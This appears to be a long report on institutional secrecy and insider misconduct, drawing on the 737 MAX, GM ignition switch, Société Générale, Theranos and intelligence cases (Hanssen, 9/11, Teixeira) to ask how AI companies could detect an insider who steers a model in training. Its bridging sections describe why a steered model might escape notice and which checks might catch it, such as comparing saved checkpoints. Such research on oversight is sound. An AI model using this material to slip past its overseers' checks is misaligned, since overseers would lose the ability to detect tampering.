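The Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an old airliner, entered service in 2017. Two crashed, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

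Boeing originally designed MCAS to correct how the 737 MAX handled in certain steep, high-speed turns, where its larger engines made it behave differently from earlier 737s. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees. It acted only if the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air and the force of the turn were both unusually high. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where a larger movement was needed to have the same effect. The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time and no longer required a high turning force, so one bad sensor could set off a powerful movement soon after take-off.

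The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft, heard about MCAS early. Boeing's staff mentioned it at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). They presented it as a modification of an existing system on the older 737, so it was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA, according to a government inspector general quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. This description made some sense for the small version of MCAS, but nobody revisited it when Boeing expanded the system.

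The inspector general found that Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents detailing the 2016 change. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reported that the FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements said they did not. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reported that Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to some FAA staff but played down its significance.

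Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and an FAA official agreed. According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, he believed that MCAS was still as originally designed, because Boeing had not told him it had become more powerful. His decision was reasonable given what he had been told. The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the first crash.

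The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, also found that the FAA was partly aware of MCAS, but that information about it had reached disconnected groups in fragments, which made its implications hard to recognise. The panel believed that the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded a special review of this new use of the stabiliser if they had known the details.

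Knowledge was fragmented within Boeing too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, was responsible for telling the FAA's training staff about MCAS and had handled the request to remove it from the manual. In November 2016, months after Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, he encountered the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". If that message is accurate, he had not known about the change until then.

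Prosecutors alleged that Forkner then hid from the FAA what he had learned, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing had already admitted that two of its technical pilots deceived the FAA, and had agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. In 2024 the department said that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The two sides reached a new agreement without a guilty plea, and the judge dismissed the case at the government's request in November 2025. No individual was convicted, and no trial established how far up the company any deception went.

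The 737 MAX case therefore involves more than structural secrecy. Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound minor, because airlines would save money if their pilots did not need simulator training. Investigators for the House committee's Democratic majority described a "culture of concealment", which JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists as one of their report's five themes. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Even on the harshest reading, people hid or minimised a fact to protect a sales advantage and did not intend to build an aircraft that would crash.

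The Indonesian accident report on Lion Air describes a smaller example of lost knowledge. The evening before the crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, which saved the flight. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not that cutting the power had solved the problem. The next morning's crew did not have this information, as the House committee also notes, and all 189 people on board died.

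### One part number, two switches

An engineer at General Motors approved a change to a part, and the company's investigators failed to discover it for years. In 2014, GM hired the law firm of Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken more than a decade to recall cars with a defective ignition switch. The Valukas report (2014) is the main account.

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small GM cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while the car was travelling. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved it in 2002 even though it took less force to turn than GM's specification required.

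Complaints about stalling cars began around the time the Cobalt went on sale in 2004. The engineers who handled them classed the problem as one of customer convenience, reasoning that a driver could still steer and brake a stalled car. They did not realise that the ignition switch causing the stalls also disabled the airbags. Other staff were investigating why airbags had failed in certain crashes, but did not know about the switch. This was a hidden profile, because the two groups could have explained the airbag failures by combining what they knew. A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in a 2007 report on a fatal crash. GM had a copy in its files, but its investigators did not use it for years.

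In April 2006, DeGiorgio approved a new version of the switch from the supplier, Delphi, with a longer spring and plunger that made it harder to turn. A change like this would normally get a new part number, but he kept the old one, so GM's records listed both versions as the same part.

The investigators' best clue was that the airbag failures occurred in cars up to the 2007 model year and not in later ones, so something had presumably changed. The parts records did not show a change to the switch, and when they asked DeGiorgio, he said he had made no change that would explain the pattern. In 2012, GM engineers measured switches in a salvage yard and found that the older ones turned more easily, but they still could not explain why.

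Mark Hood, an engineer from outside GM, eventually discovered that the ignition switch had been changed. He was hired by the lawyer for the parents of Brooke Melton, a nurse who had died in a 2005 Cobalt, who were suing GM. Hood bought a replacement switch with the same part number as the one from Melton's car and found that the spring and plunger were different. In April 2013 the lawyer asked Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, about the difference under oath, and DeGiorgio denied authorising a change. That October, Delphi, the switch's supplier, produced the approval he had signed. GM began the recall in February 2014, and a compensation fund later attributed 124 deaths to the switch.

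DeGiorgio told Valukas's team that he did not remember approving the change. His motive remains unclear, but the new switch was safer than the old one, so this was not sabotage of the product. Prosecutors did not charge anyone at GM. The company paid $900 million in 2015 under an agreement that deferred criminal charges.

Besides DeGiorgio, GM's committees also contributed to the delay, as one after another discussed the switch without anyone taking charge of it. Employees described the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at others to say they were responsible, and the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan nobody intended to carry out. Psychologists would call both diffusion of responsibility.

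### From rockets, aircraft and cars to AI models

In each of these organisations, people relied on a label that was no longer true. NASA's tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed, the FAA official thought of MCAS as the small function he had heard about, and GM's investigators trusted the part number. AI companies also rely on labels, such as the name of a dataset or a note that an update is routine, and nobody has time to check them all. Hood discovered the change at GM by comparing the two switches themselves. Colleagues at an AI company could also compare two saved checkpoints or two versions of a dataset, probably in less time, if the company had kept both and gave them access.

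The GM case also shows how much an investigation can depend on one person's answer. The investigators asked the right question of the engineer who knew the switch best, and his answer, whether he was lying or had forgotten, set them back for years.

The Thiokol engineers failed because they lacked the authority to stop the launch, so better records would not have been enough. McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz after the telephone conference, but they told him it was not his concern, and he had no established way to reach Aldrich without going through them. An AI safety tester who fully understood a suspicious change could fail in the same way if the only people to tell were the managers who had ordered the change.

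None of the three is a proven case of someone trying to subvert a project, so the comparison could make insider misuse look easier or harder to detect than it is. Most of the people involved were not trying to hide a change from their colleagues, and they left memos and signatures that investigators could find, whereas a deliberate insider would take more care. The faults also caused deaths, which brought in commissions, courts and lawyers with the power to demand documents, but a steered model might do nothing so visible. On the other hand, the normalisation of deviance took years at NASA, and an insider working on a single training run may have only months to make colleagues comfortable with something odd.

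The three cases show that a large change or a known danger can get past formal review, but not how often this happens, let alone how often a hostile change would succeed. They are famous because review failed, and successful reviews get much less study. Vaughan mentions that the booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had previously brought about a two-month launch delay, but that success did not lead to a presidential inquiry.

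## How do frauds inside companies stay hidden, and who uncovers them?

Occupational fraud, in which people use their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense, resembles insider misuse more closely than an engineering disaster does. Someone committing fraud has to fool their colleagues, while few people at NASA, Boeing or General Motors were trying to. Fraud is also common enough for researchers to count cases.

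### What fraud investigators report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has collected cases from its members since the 1990s. For its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), members described 2,402 frauds from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and managers' reviews 13%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed a little under a quarter of all the frauds. Most other tips came from customers, vendors and anonymous sources.

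The investigators attributed 33% of the frauds mainly to a lack of necessary controls and another 19% mainly to someone overriding an existing control.

| Who committed the fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |
| One person | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
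| Two people | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more people | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

Executives have access to more money than clerks, which may explain most of the difference in losses but does not explain why their frauds lasted almost three times as long. Part of the reason is probably that executives are better placed to falsify financial statements, and frauds of that type lasted a median of 24 months. Frauds with more conspirators had larger losses but the same median duration, even though each additional conspirator was another person who might talk. Nearly half of the frauds involved at least two people, which is a reason for caution about any control that relies on a second person's approval.

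All these figures describe frauds that somebody caught. ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case they had recently completed, and accepted it only if the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible. The 12 months is therefore how long detected frauds lasted, and the 43% is the share of those frauds that were detected through a tip. A kind of fraud that colleagues never noticed would not change either number.

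The rate of useful tips was only about 1.2 times as high among employees trained to recognise fraud as among untrained employees, after allowing for how common training was. ACFE reports that trained employees were more than twice as likely to give a useful tip, because 71% of the employees who gave one had received training. But 67% of the organisations in the sample trained their employees, so most tips would have come from trained staff even if training made no difference.

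### Who exposes fraud by a company's leaders

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds by management at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that seemed frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had started the exposure. They sometimes credited someone other than the person the press celebrated. Sherron Watkins, for example, became famous as the whistleblower at the energy company Enron, but they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. Most of the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the cases may have been negligence or error.

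The company itself revealed about 30% of the frauds, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. No single group dominated in the other 152 cases. Employees exposed 17% of them, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, exposed 7%.

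Dyck and colleagues explain this pattern partly by access to information. Employees come across signs of fraud in their ordinary work, whereas the SEC has to look for them. Having inside information made a group 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. The advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the largest frauds, presumably because a large enough fraud is worth an outsider's effort to investigate.

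Financial incentives also mattered. Under US law, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

Most employees who speak up can expect no such reward. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% alleged that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress introduced in 2002 had helped. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors at fraudulent companies who had not exposed it. These figures probably understate the harm from speaking up, because people who expected to suffer most had the strongest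 reason to keep quiet.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, the same researchers (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) later estimated how much fraud goes undetected. They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, when its clients had to find new auditors and came under extra scrutiny, whether or not anyone suspected them. If Andersen's clients were about as honest as other companies, and the scrutiny exposed nearly all their existing frauds, the difference between their detection rate and that of other companies shows how much fraud normally goes undetected.

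On this reasoning, only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and about 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in any given year. The undetected share may be higher, because the new auditors surely missed some frauds too. The detected share ranges from 29% to 52% depending on how misconduct is defined, so even at the top of that range, people looking afresh at a company's books found about twice as much as the usual observers had.

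### One trader and 74 alerts

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €6.4 billion closing the positions of one trader, Jérôme Kerviel. He had made a hidden profit of €1.5 billion the year before, so the overall loss was €4.9 billion. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, reconstructs what happened.

Kerviel's desk sold a type of option and was supposed to hedge the risk. The whole desk had a market risk limit of €125 million. From 2005 he made unauthorised bets on shares and stock indices, and hid them behind invented trades that appeared to cancel them out. The hidden bets reached €30 billion in October 2007 and €49 billion the following January.

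The bank had segregated its duties so that traders made the deals, a "middle office" recorded and checked them, a "back office" settled them, and accountants and risk managers ran their own checks. The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008, of which 39 were directly linked to the fraud and another 25 indirectly. The alerts reached many different units, and staff explained nearly all of them away.

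| Who noticed | What they saw | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Middle office | Repeated trades with no proper counterparty | Procedures did not tell staff to verify Kerviel's answers |
| Back office | A trade that did not match the clearing firm's records | An email said the trade would be cancelled |
| Group accountants | Gaps of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's figures and a subsidiary's | Operations staff blamed a wrongly entered counterparty |
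| Market risk staff | Breached limits and sudden jumps in risk, in 25 separate alerts | They blamed recurring problems with recording trades |
| Staff checking brokers' fees | Unexpectedly high commissions | Their task was only to check that the fees matched the invoices |

The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had failed to follow procedure. They concluded that people had done their own tasks without checking further or telling their superiors, even when the sums were enormous. Many of those tasks were to clear up a discrepancy, which Kerviel could do for them by cancelling the invented trade. That also removed the evidence. He varied the trades, so he seldom had to explain himself to the same people twice, and he used forged emails on seven occasions.

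Kerviel's managers missed other signs. His desk had no manager for about two and a half months in early 2007, when he approved the earnings of his own main portfolio. The next manager had no trading experience. Kerviel's declared earnings for 2007 were six times those of the year before and made up 59% of the desk's total. In November, a futures exchange wrote to the bank about his trading, which included buying contracts worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours. The compliance staff passed his explanation to his manager, who did nothing.

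Kerviel was also reluctant to take holidays, perhaps because someone else would then have looked after his trades. A senior manager raised this four times but accepted his excuses. In ACFE's sample, frauds lasted a median of eight months at organisations that rotated jobs or made holidays compulsory, and 12 months at those that did neither. Organisations with such rules may also be more careful in other ways, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

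Kerviel was caught because the bank's accountants had a copy of the data that he could not change. On 7 January 2008, risk staff noticed a huge exposure from eight of his trades. A colleague asked him about it and later admitted that she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the risk staff closed the matter the next day. But the accountants who calculated how much capital the bank had to hold were using data sent to them on 8 January, which still included the eight trades, so their result was far too high.

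The accountants did not understand Kerviel's explanation either, but they took the problem to their managers. On 17 January, people from several accounting units questioned him together. He changed his story, saying that the trades were with a different firm, and the next day he produced forged documents to support this. On the Saturday, his colleagues contacted that firm directly and learnt that the trades did not exist. This was four days after the accountants first questioned the trades and more than two years after the fraud began.

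*Mission Green*, the bank's account of its own failure, concluded that Kerviel's superiors had not known about the fraud, which was convenient for the bank. Kerviel insisted that they had known, and they denied it, according to the French news site Mediapart. It quotes a report that doubted his direct superior's denial because there had been so many alerts. A review by the accounting firm PwC found that the bank's control staff lacked the resources to keep up with its traders, according to Risk.net's *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*.

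Société Générale's inspectors also suspected Kerviel's trading assistant, who had entered almost 15% of the invented trades. The assistant belonged to a separate division and was supposed to be the first check on Kerviel. If the two were colluding, separating their duties helped hide the fraud, because other departments trusted explanations that seemed independent. The inspectors left this question to the courts, which tried only Kerviel. He was convicted in 2010, but in 2016 an appeal court ordered him to repay just €1 million, because the bank's failings had contributed to the loss.

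### Theranos

At the blood-testing company Theranos, the leaders themselves hid the truth. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, said the company's small machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Investors put in more than $700 million, and in 2014 they valued the company at about $9 billion. In a 2018 complaint, the SEC alleged that the machine could perform only a small number of tests and that Theranos ran most patients' tests on other manufacturers' equipment.

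The journalist John Carreyrou, who exposed Theranos in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2015, describes in *Bad Blood* (2018) how the company's leaders kept staff apart. In the early years, its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, discouraged the engineers who built the machine from talking to the chemists who developed the tests. When a prototype failed, the lead engineer could not tell whether his own parts or the chemistry were at fault. Only Holmes, who received reports from both groups, had the full picture.

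Once Theranos began testing patients in 2013, it kept its own machines in one laboratory and commercial ones in another. According to Carreyrou, managers told staff not to enter or leave the room that held its own machines while a state inspector was visiting. Theranos could justify the secrecy because it had competitors and its technology was supposedly a valuable trade secret. An employee who knew little about another team's work therefore had no particular reason to find that suspicious.

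Compartmentalisation only partly explains how the fraud at Theranos stayed hidden, because some people understood enough to object. Carreyrou recounts that Holmes fired the chief financial officer in 2006, after he complained that the company was showing investors faked demonstrations. In 2014 a young employee, Tyler Shultz, wrote to Holmes about unreliable results and failed quality checks. The company's president, Ramesh Balwani, sent a scathing reply, and Shultz resigned. His grandfather, the former US secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the board and believed Holmes. Theranos also used confidentiality agreements and expensive lawyers to discourage former staff from talking.

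Most of the people who exposed Theranos had worked in its laboratory, where they could compare the machines' results with what the company told patients. The laboratory's former director spoke to Carreyrou, as did Shultz. Another former employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Its inspectors found problems serious enough to endanger patients, and Theranos later voided two years of results from its machines. In 2022, juries convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and Balwani of defrauding investors and patients.

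### Using gaps and creating them

Kerviel took advantage of gaps between departments, but he had not created those gaps and could not keep them open. He could not stop an accountant from keeping a copy of the data or several units from calling him to a meeting. Holmes, by contrast, could decide which teams spoke to each other, what each was told, and whether someone who complained kept their job.

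Segregation of duties works only if the person doing the checking is free to disagree. At Société Générale, most of the people who checked Kerviel's trades did not depend on him for their jobs and could take their doubts to someone above him. Too few of them did so, but once the accountants did, the bank uncovered the fraud within days.

A leader who commits fraud may oversee both teams working on a divided task. Neither team has to break a rule. The leader can give each team work that looks reasonable on its own, and tell anyone who raises concerns that the other team has already resolved them. If that fails, the leader can move that person to another project. Dividing the work more finely may even help the leader hide the fraud, because each person then sees less of the work. Auditing standards treat management override of controls as a risk in every company, however good those controls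 are.

In ACFE's data, investigators named override of controls as the main weakness in about 20% of frauds at every rank, so the figures do not show that executives override controls more often than other people do. Investigators may have counted any way of getting around a control as override, including a clerk's. Executives may also have less need to override controls. In 20% of their frauds, investigators instead blamed a poor "tone at the top", meaning the example that leaders set. Executives' frauds last longer, which is better evidence that rank gives an advantage, although the difference could also reflect the kinds of fraud they commit.

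A fraudster's rank also affects what happens once someone suspects them. Among whistleblowers in ACFE's sample who went to a person instead of using a hotline or other formal channel, 32% chose their direct supervisor, more than chose anyone else. This is sensible unless the supervisor is the one stealing. Among culprits identified by an investigation, 12% of owners and executives received no punishment from their organisation, compared with 2% of ordinary employees. Staff who have seen this happen may reasonably conclude that reporting an executive is not worth the risk.

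The most useful check on leaders may therefore be someone they cannot fire. A federal regulator and a newspaper investigated Theranos, and journalists and industry regulators also played a prominent part in the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied. But Carreyrou and the regulator relied on former employees who had seen enough to know what was wrong. The laboratory staff would have had much less to report if Holmes had kept them as ignorant as the early engineers.

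### What a steered model leaves behind

Fraud tends to cause a loss that must eventually appear in the accounts. Kerviel's bets affected the bank's cash, its brokerage fees and the capital it had to hold, so people who knew nothing about his trades could still notice figures that made no sense. A steered AI model may cause no such loss, so staff would have no discrepancy in the accounts to notice and no outside firm to check with.

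Misuse of an AI model may also draw fewer complaints from outsiders. Customers and vendors provided almost a third of the tips in ACFE's cases, presumably often because they had lost money or seen a suspicious invoice. Someone who receives slightly slanted advice from a model may never realise it, and a model has hardly any outside users before its public release.

An AI company may also have less time to catch an insider. Kerviel had to sustain his fraud for years, and the inspectors identified more than 1,000 false entries, each of which gave someone a chance to notice. An insider who altered a model might have much less to hide after the training run ended, and a run that takes a few months is shorter than the 12 months that the median detected fraud lasted. If corporate frauds usually escape notice even though large companies must publish audited accounts, an AI company should not assume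 that its staff would notice a steered model without looking for one.

AI companies have one advantage over banks: their staff can test a saved checkpoint years later, provided the person under suspicion could not alter the copy. Kerviel, by contrast, could cancel a trade before anyone examined it.

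## What does need-to-know secrecy gain and lose in national security?

Intelligence agencies and armed forces have to give their staff secrets that a foreign government would pay for. They vet people first, then limit what each person can see. Some of the worst betrayals happened despite these precautions, and the limits sometimes kept honest colleagues from noticing a danger.

### How clearances work

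In the United States, someone who needs classified information fills in a long questionnaire about their debts, drug use, criminal record, past jobs and relatives abroad. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. Officials then decide whether to grant a *security clearance*, which makes the person eligible to see secrets up to a certain level. The three levels are defined by the harm that disclosure could be expected to cause to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

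Investigators used to repeat the check every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. *Continuous vetting* has largely replaced those reviews. Computers now search criminal, financial and other records for as long as the person holds the clearance.

To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know it. For the most sensitive material, the person must also be on the access list for its compartment.

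| Measure | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Background vetting | Trusting someone who is already disloyal, dishonest or open to pressure |
| Continuous vetting | Still trusting someone whose circumstances have changed |
| Clearance level | Showing the gravest secrets to people who passed only a light check |
| Compartment | Losing many secrets through one person |
| Need-to-know | Letting cleared people read whatever interests them |

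Vetting is a judgement about a person, often made on thin evidence, and compartments limit the damage if that judgement is wrong. The security researchers Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer write in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* that many practices for managing trusted staff have little solid research behind them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests (Bunn and Sagan, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, 2014).

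### One spy, with and without compartments

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows what compartments can protect, because the spy Klaus Fuchs worked in a closed part of it and then in a more open one. Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to New York with a British team in December 1943 and worked on a method of enriching uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted people to know only what their jobs required. Fuchs told his Soviet contact a great deal about the enrichment method, but he could only guess that the plant would be somewhere in the South, perhaps Georgia or Alabama (it was in Tennessee), and he knew little about the work on plutonium.

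In August 1944, Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had persuaded Groves to let its scientists discuss each other's work, because he thought they could not solve the problems otherwise. By June 1945, Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Strict compartments might not have stopped him, since his own job included calculations for that bomb. In New York, however, they had clearly kept him from revealing more.

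The compartments also put workers in danger. The physicist Richard Feynman recounts in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985) that staff at the Tennessee plant were handling uranium in water without knowing what it was for. The army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction in water. A visitor from Los Alamos happened to notice the danger, and Oppenheimer insisted that the plant's staff learn enough to work safely.

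### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spied for Moscow, with long breaks, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He betrayed dozens of people who were secretly helping the United States, at least three of whom were executed. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes him as careless rather than brilliant and reports that his colleagues had seen many signs that he could not be trusted.

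In the mid-1980s, Hanssen's subordinates in New York saw him mishandle classified material but did not tell his superiors. A few years later, he revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was interviewing. His colleagues then tried informally to keep secrets from him, and a supervisor heard about the incident but wrote nothing down. In 1990, his brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, learned that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in cash in a drawer. Wauck told a supervisor in Chicago, who dismissed the matter. The two men remember the conversation differently, but the Inspector General believed Wauck had said enough to justify a follow-up.

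In the early 1990s, Hanssen broke into his colleagues' computers and read files on Soviet spies. He then reported the break-in himself, as though he had done it to expose a security flaw, and nobody questioned it. A few years later, while on loan to the State Department, he tried to install a password-breaking program on his FBI computer. The FBI's computer specialists found it and told the security manager, who accepted Hanssen's explanation that he had wanted to connect a colour printer.

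A security officer with a complete file on Hanssen would have been best placed to combine these signs, but no such file existed. None of the breaches appeared in his personnel or security records, and the FBI had no central office that collected doubts about its staff. The security manager who heard about the printer therefore could not look up the earlier break-in or the cash. Even the investigators who did Hanssen's only background reinvestigation, in 1996, did not have his personnel and security files. Their job was to collect information, and nobody analysed it properly.

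A complete file might not have exposed Hanssen as a spy. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded only that the breaches showed he was unfit to handle secrets, so with a complete file he would more likely have just lost his access. The FBI's computer system held better evidence, a record of his repeated searches for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. He would have struggled to explain those searches innocently. But the FBI checked such records only after someone had made an allegation.

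Weak compartments made the FBI's search for a spy much harder. In 1986, the FBI learned that the Soviet Union had arrested two KGB officers who were secretly working for the FBI. A hunt for the source of a leak normally starts with a list of everyone who knew the secret. Six FBI staff tried to make this list, but documents had circulated so loosely that they could not tell who had seen information about the two cases. They investigated nobody and reported in 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

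By 1993, a joint CIA and FBI team had a list of 40 CIA employees, including Ames, with access to the operations betrayed in 1985 and 1986. The team drew up no comparable list for the FBI. After Ames was arrested in 1994, the FBI looked for a second spy and spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. Some senior managers doubted he was the spy but deferred to the investigators. The FBI turned to Hanssen only in late 2000, when it received information that identified him.

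Hanssen's case therefore supports stricter compartments for files on secret sources, which too many people at the FBI could read. It also supports more sharing of concerns about staff, because too few people knew what their colleagues had noticed about Hanssen. The Inspector General recommended both enforcing need-to-know and creating a central store of such concerns. An official follow-up reported by GCN (2007) found that the FBI had improved its system security by 2007, but that some of the work was still incomplete or lacking.

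### What nobody combined before 9/11

Nineteen al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001 and killed almost 3,000 people. The US government's 9/11 Commission (2004) found that parts of the CIA had known about two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, for more than a year. CIA officers had followed Mihdhar to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000 and knew that he had a US visa. Several people at the CIA opened a March cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but none of them acted on it.

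On 11 June 2001, FBI and CIA analysts met FBI agents in New York who were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of an American warship, the USS *Cole*. The FBI analyst, whom the Commission calls "Jane", showed the agents photographs from Malaysia. The agents asked why these people had been followed and photographed, and where the rest of the pictures were. Jane had also found reports from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, but they carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission, and she did not mention them. The reports linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents would have recognised from an earlier case.

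The CIA analyst, "Dave", knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

This was a hidden profile in which rules gave people another reason to stay silent. The agents could not tell whether Dave had nothing to add or was not allowed to share what he knew.

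In August, another FBI analyst found the old cables while researching in her spare time, and the search for the two men began. An experienced *Cole* investigator asked to join it. Jane refused, citing "the wall", a set of rules that separated intelligence work from criminal investigations. She had misunderstood the rules. The NSA had approved sharing its information with the investigator, and he could have searched for Mihdhar under the open *Cole* case. The search went instead to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days because Jane had marked it "routine". The secrecy rules were complicated, and staff who were unsure chose the stricter reading, which kept out more people than the rules were meant to.

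Secrecy explains only part of the failure. The 9/11 Commission listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot. Five mainly involved someone not passing on information. In four others, people failed to connect facts they already had or to see their significance. In the remaining one, the CIA made no plan for tracking the men across borders. The NSA could have worked out Hazmi's full name from its own database, but it waited for another agency to ask. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests while no doctor is in charge of the patient. It also thought that putting the two men on a watchlist would probably not have prevented the attacks by itself.

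### From "need to know" to "need to share"

The 9/11 Commission objected that need-to-know requires someone to decide in advance who will find a piece of information useful. Officials also had reason to withhold information, since they could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. The Commission proposed a "need-to-share" culture in which staff could search other agencies' databases. Reports would leave out how an agency had obtained the information so that more people could read them, and each search would leave a record of who made it.

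This would have addressed much of what went wrong in New York. Jane had searched an intelligence database before the meeting, but the visa was not in it because the CIA had not circulated its reports on Mihdhar. With a shared database, she could have found the visa without knowing to ask Dave. In 2004, Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies and ordered them to share information about terrorism.

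The FBI had started to loosen its controls earlier. It restricted access to its case files after Hanssen's arrest, but the restrictions apparently slowed the investigation of the September 11 attacks. The FBI relaxed them essentially without consulting its security branch, according to an official review quoted in Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002).

Wider access also gave each insider more to disclose. The State Department had begun sharing its diplomatic cables over a military network, and in 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave more than 250,000 of them to the website WikiLeaks. Investigators identified Manning because an online acquaintance reported what Manning had told them. The State Department took its cables off the network, and in 2011 President Barack Obama ordered agencies to monitor their classified systems for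 insider threats. Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA in 2013 seemed to strengthen the case for restricting access again.

The Commission had proposed wider access together with records of who read what, but agencies found it easier to widen access than to monitor it. The leaks are therefore stronger evidence against wider access without monitoring than against the full proposal. Access records are also of little use if nobody reviews them, as the FBI's failure to catch Hanssen's searches had already shown.

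### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer systems for the 102nd Intelligence Wing, an Air National Guard unit in Massachusetts. His job gave him access to Top Secret networks. He posted classified documents, including intelligence on the war in Ukraine, to a group on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

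The Air Force Inspector General reported in 2023 that members of Jack Teixeira's unit had noticed up to four times that he was reading intelligence he did not need. They had seen him taking notes on it, and his superiors had told him to stop. A smaller group knew more but deliberately withheld some of it because they feared that security officials would overreact. The Inspector General concluded that a full report from any of them could have ended the leaks months earlier. The investigation found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was passing documents to anyone, according to Stars and Stripes (2023).

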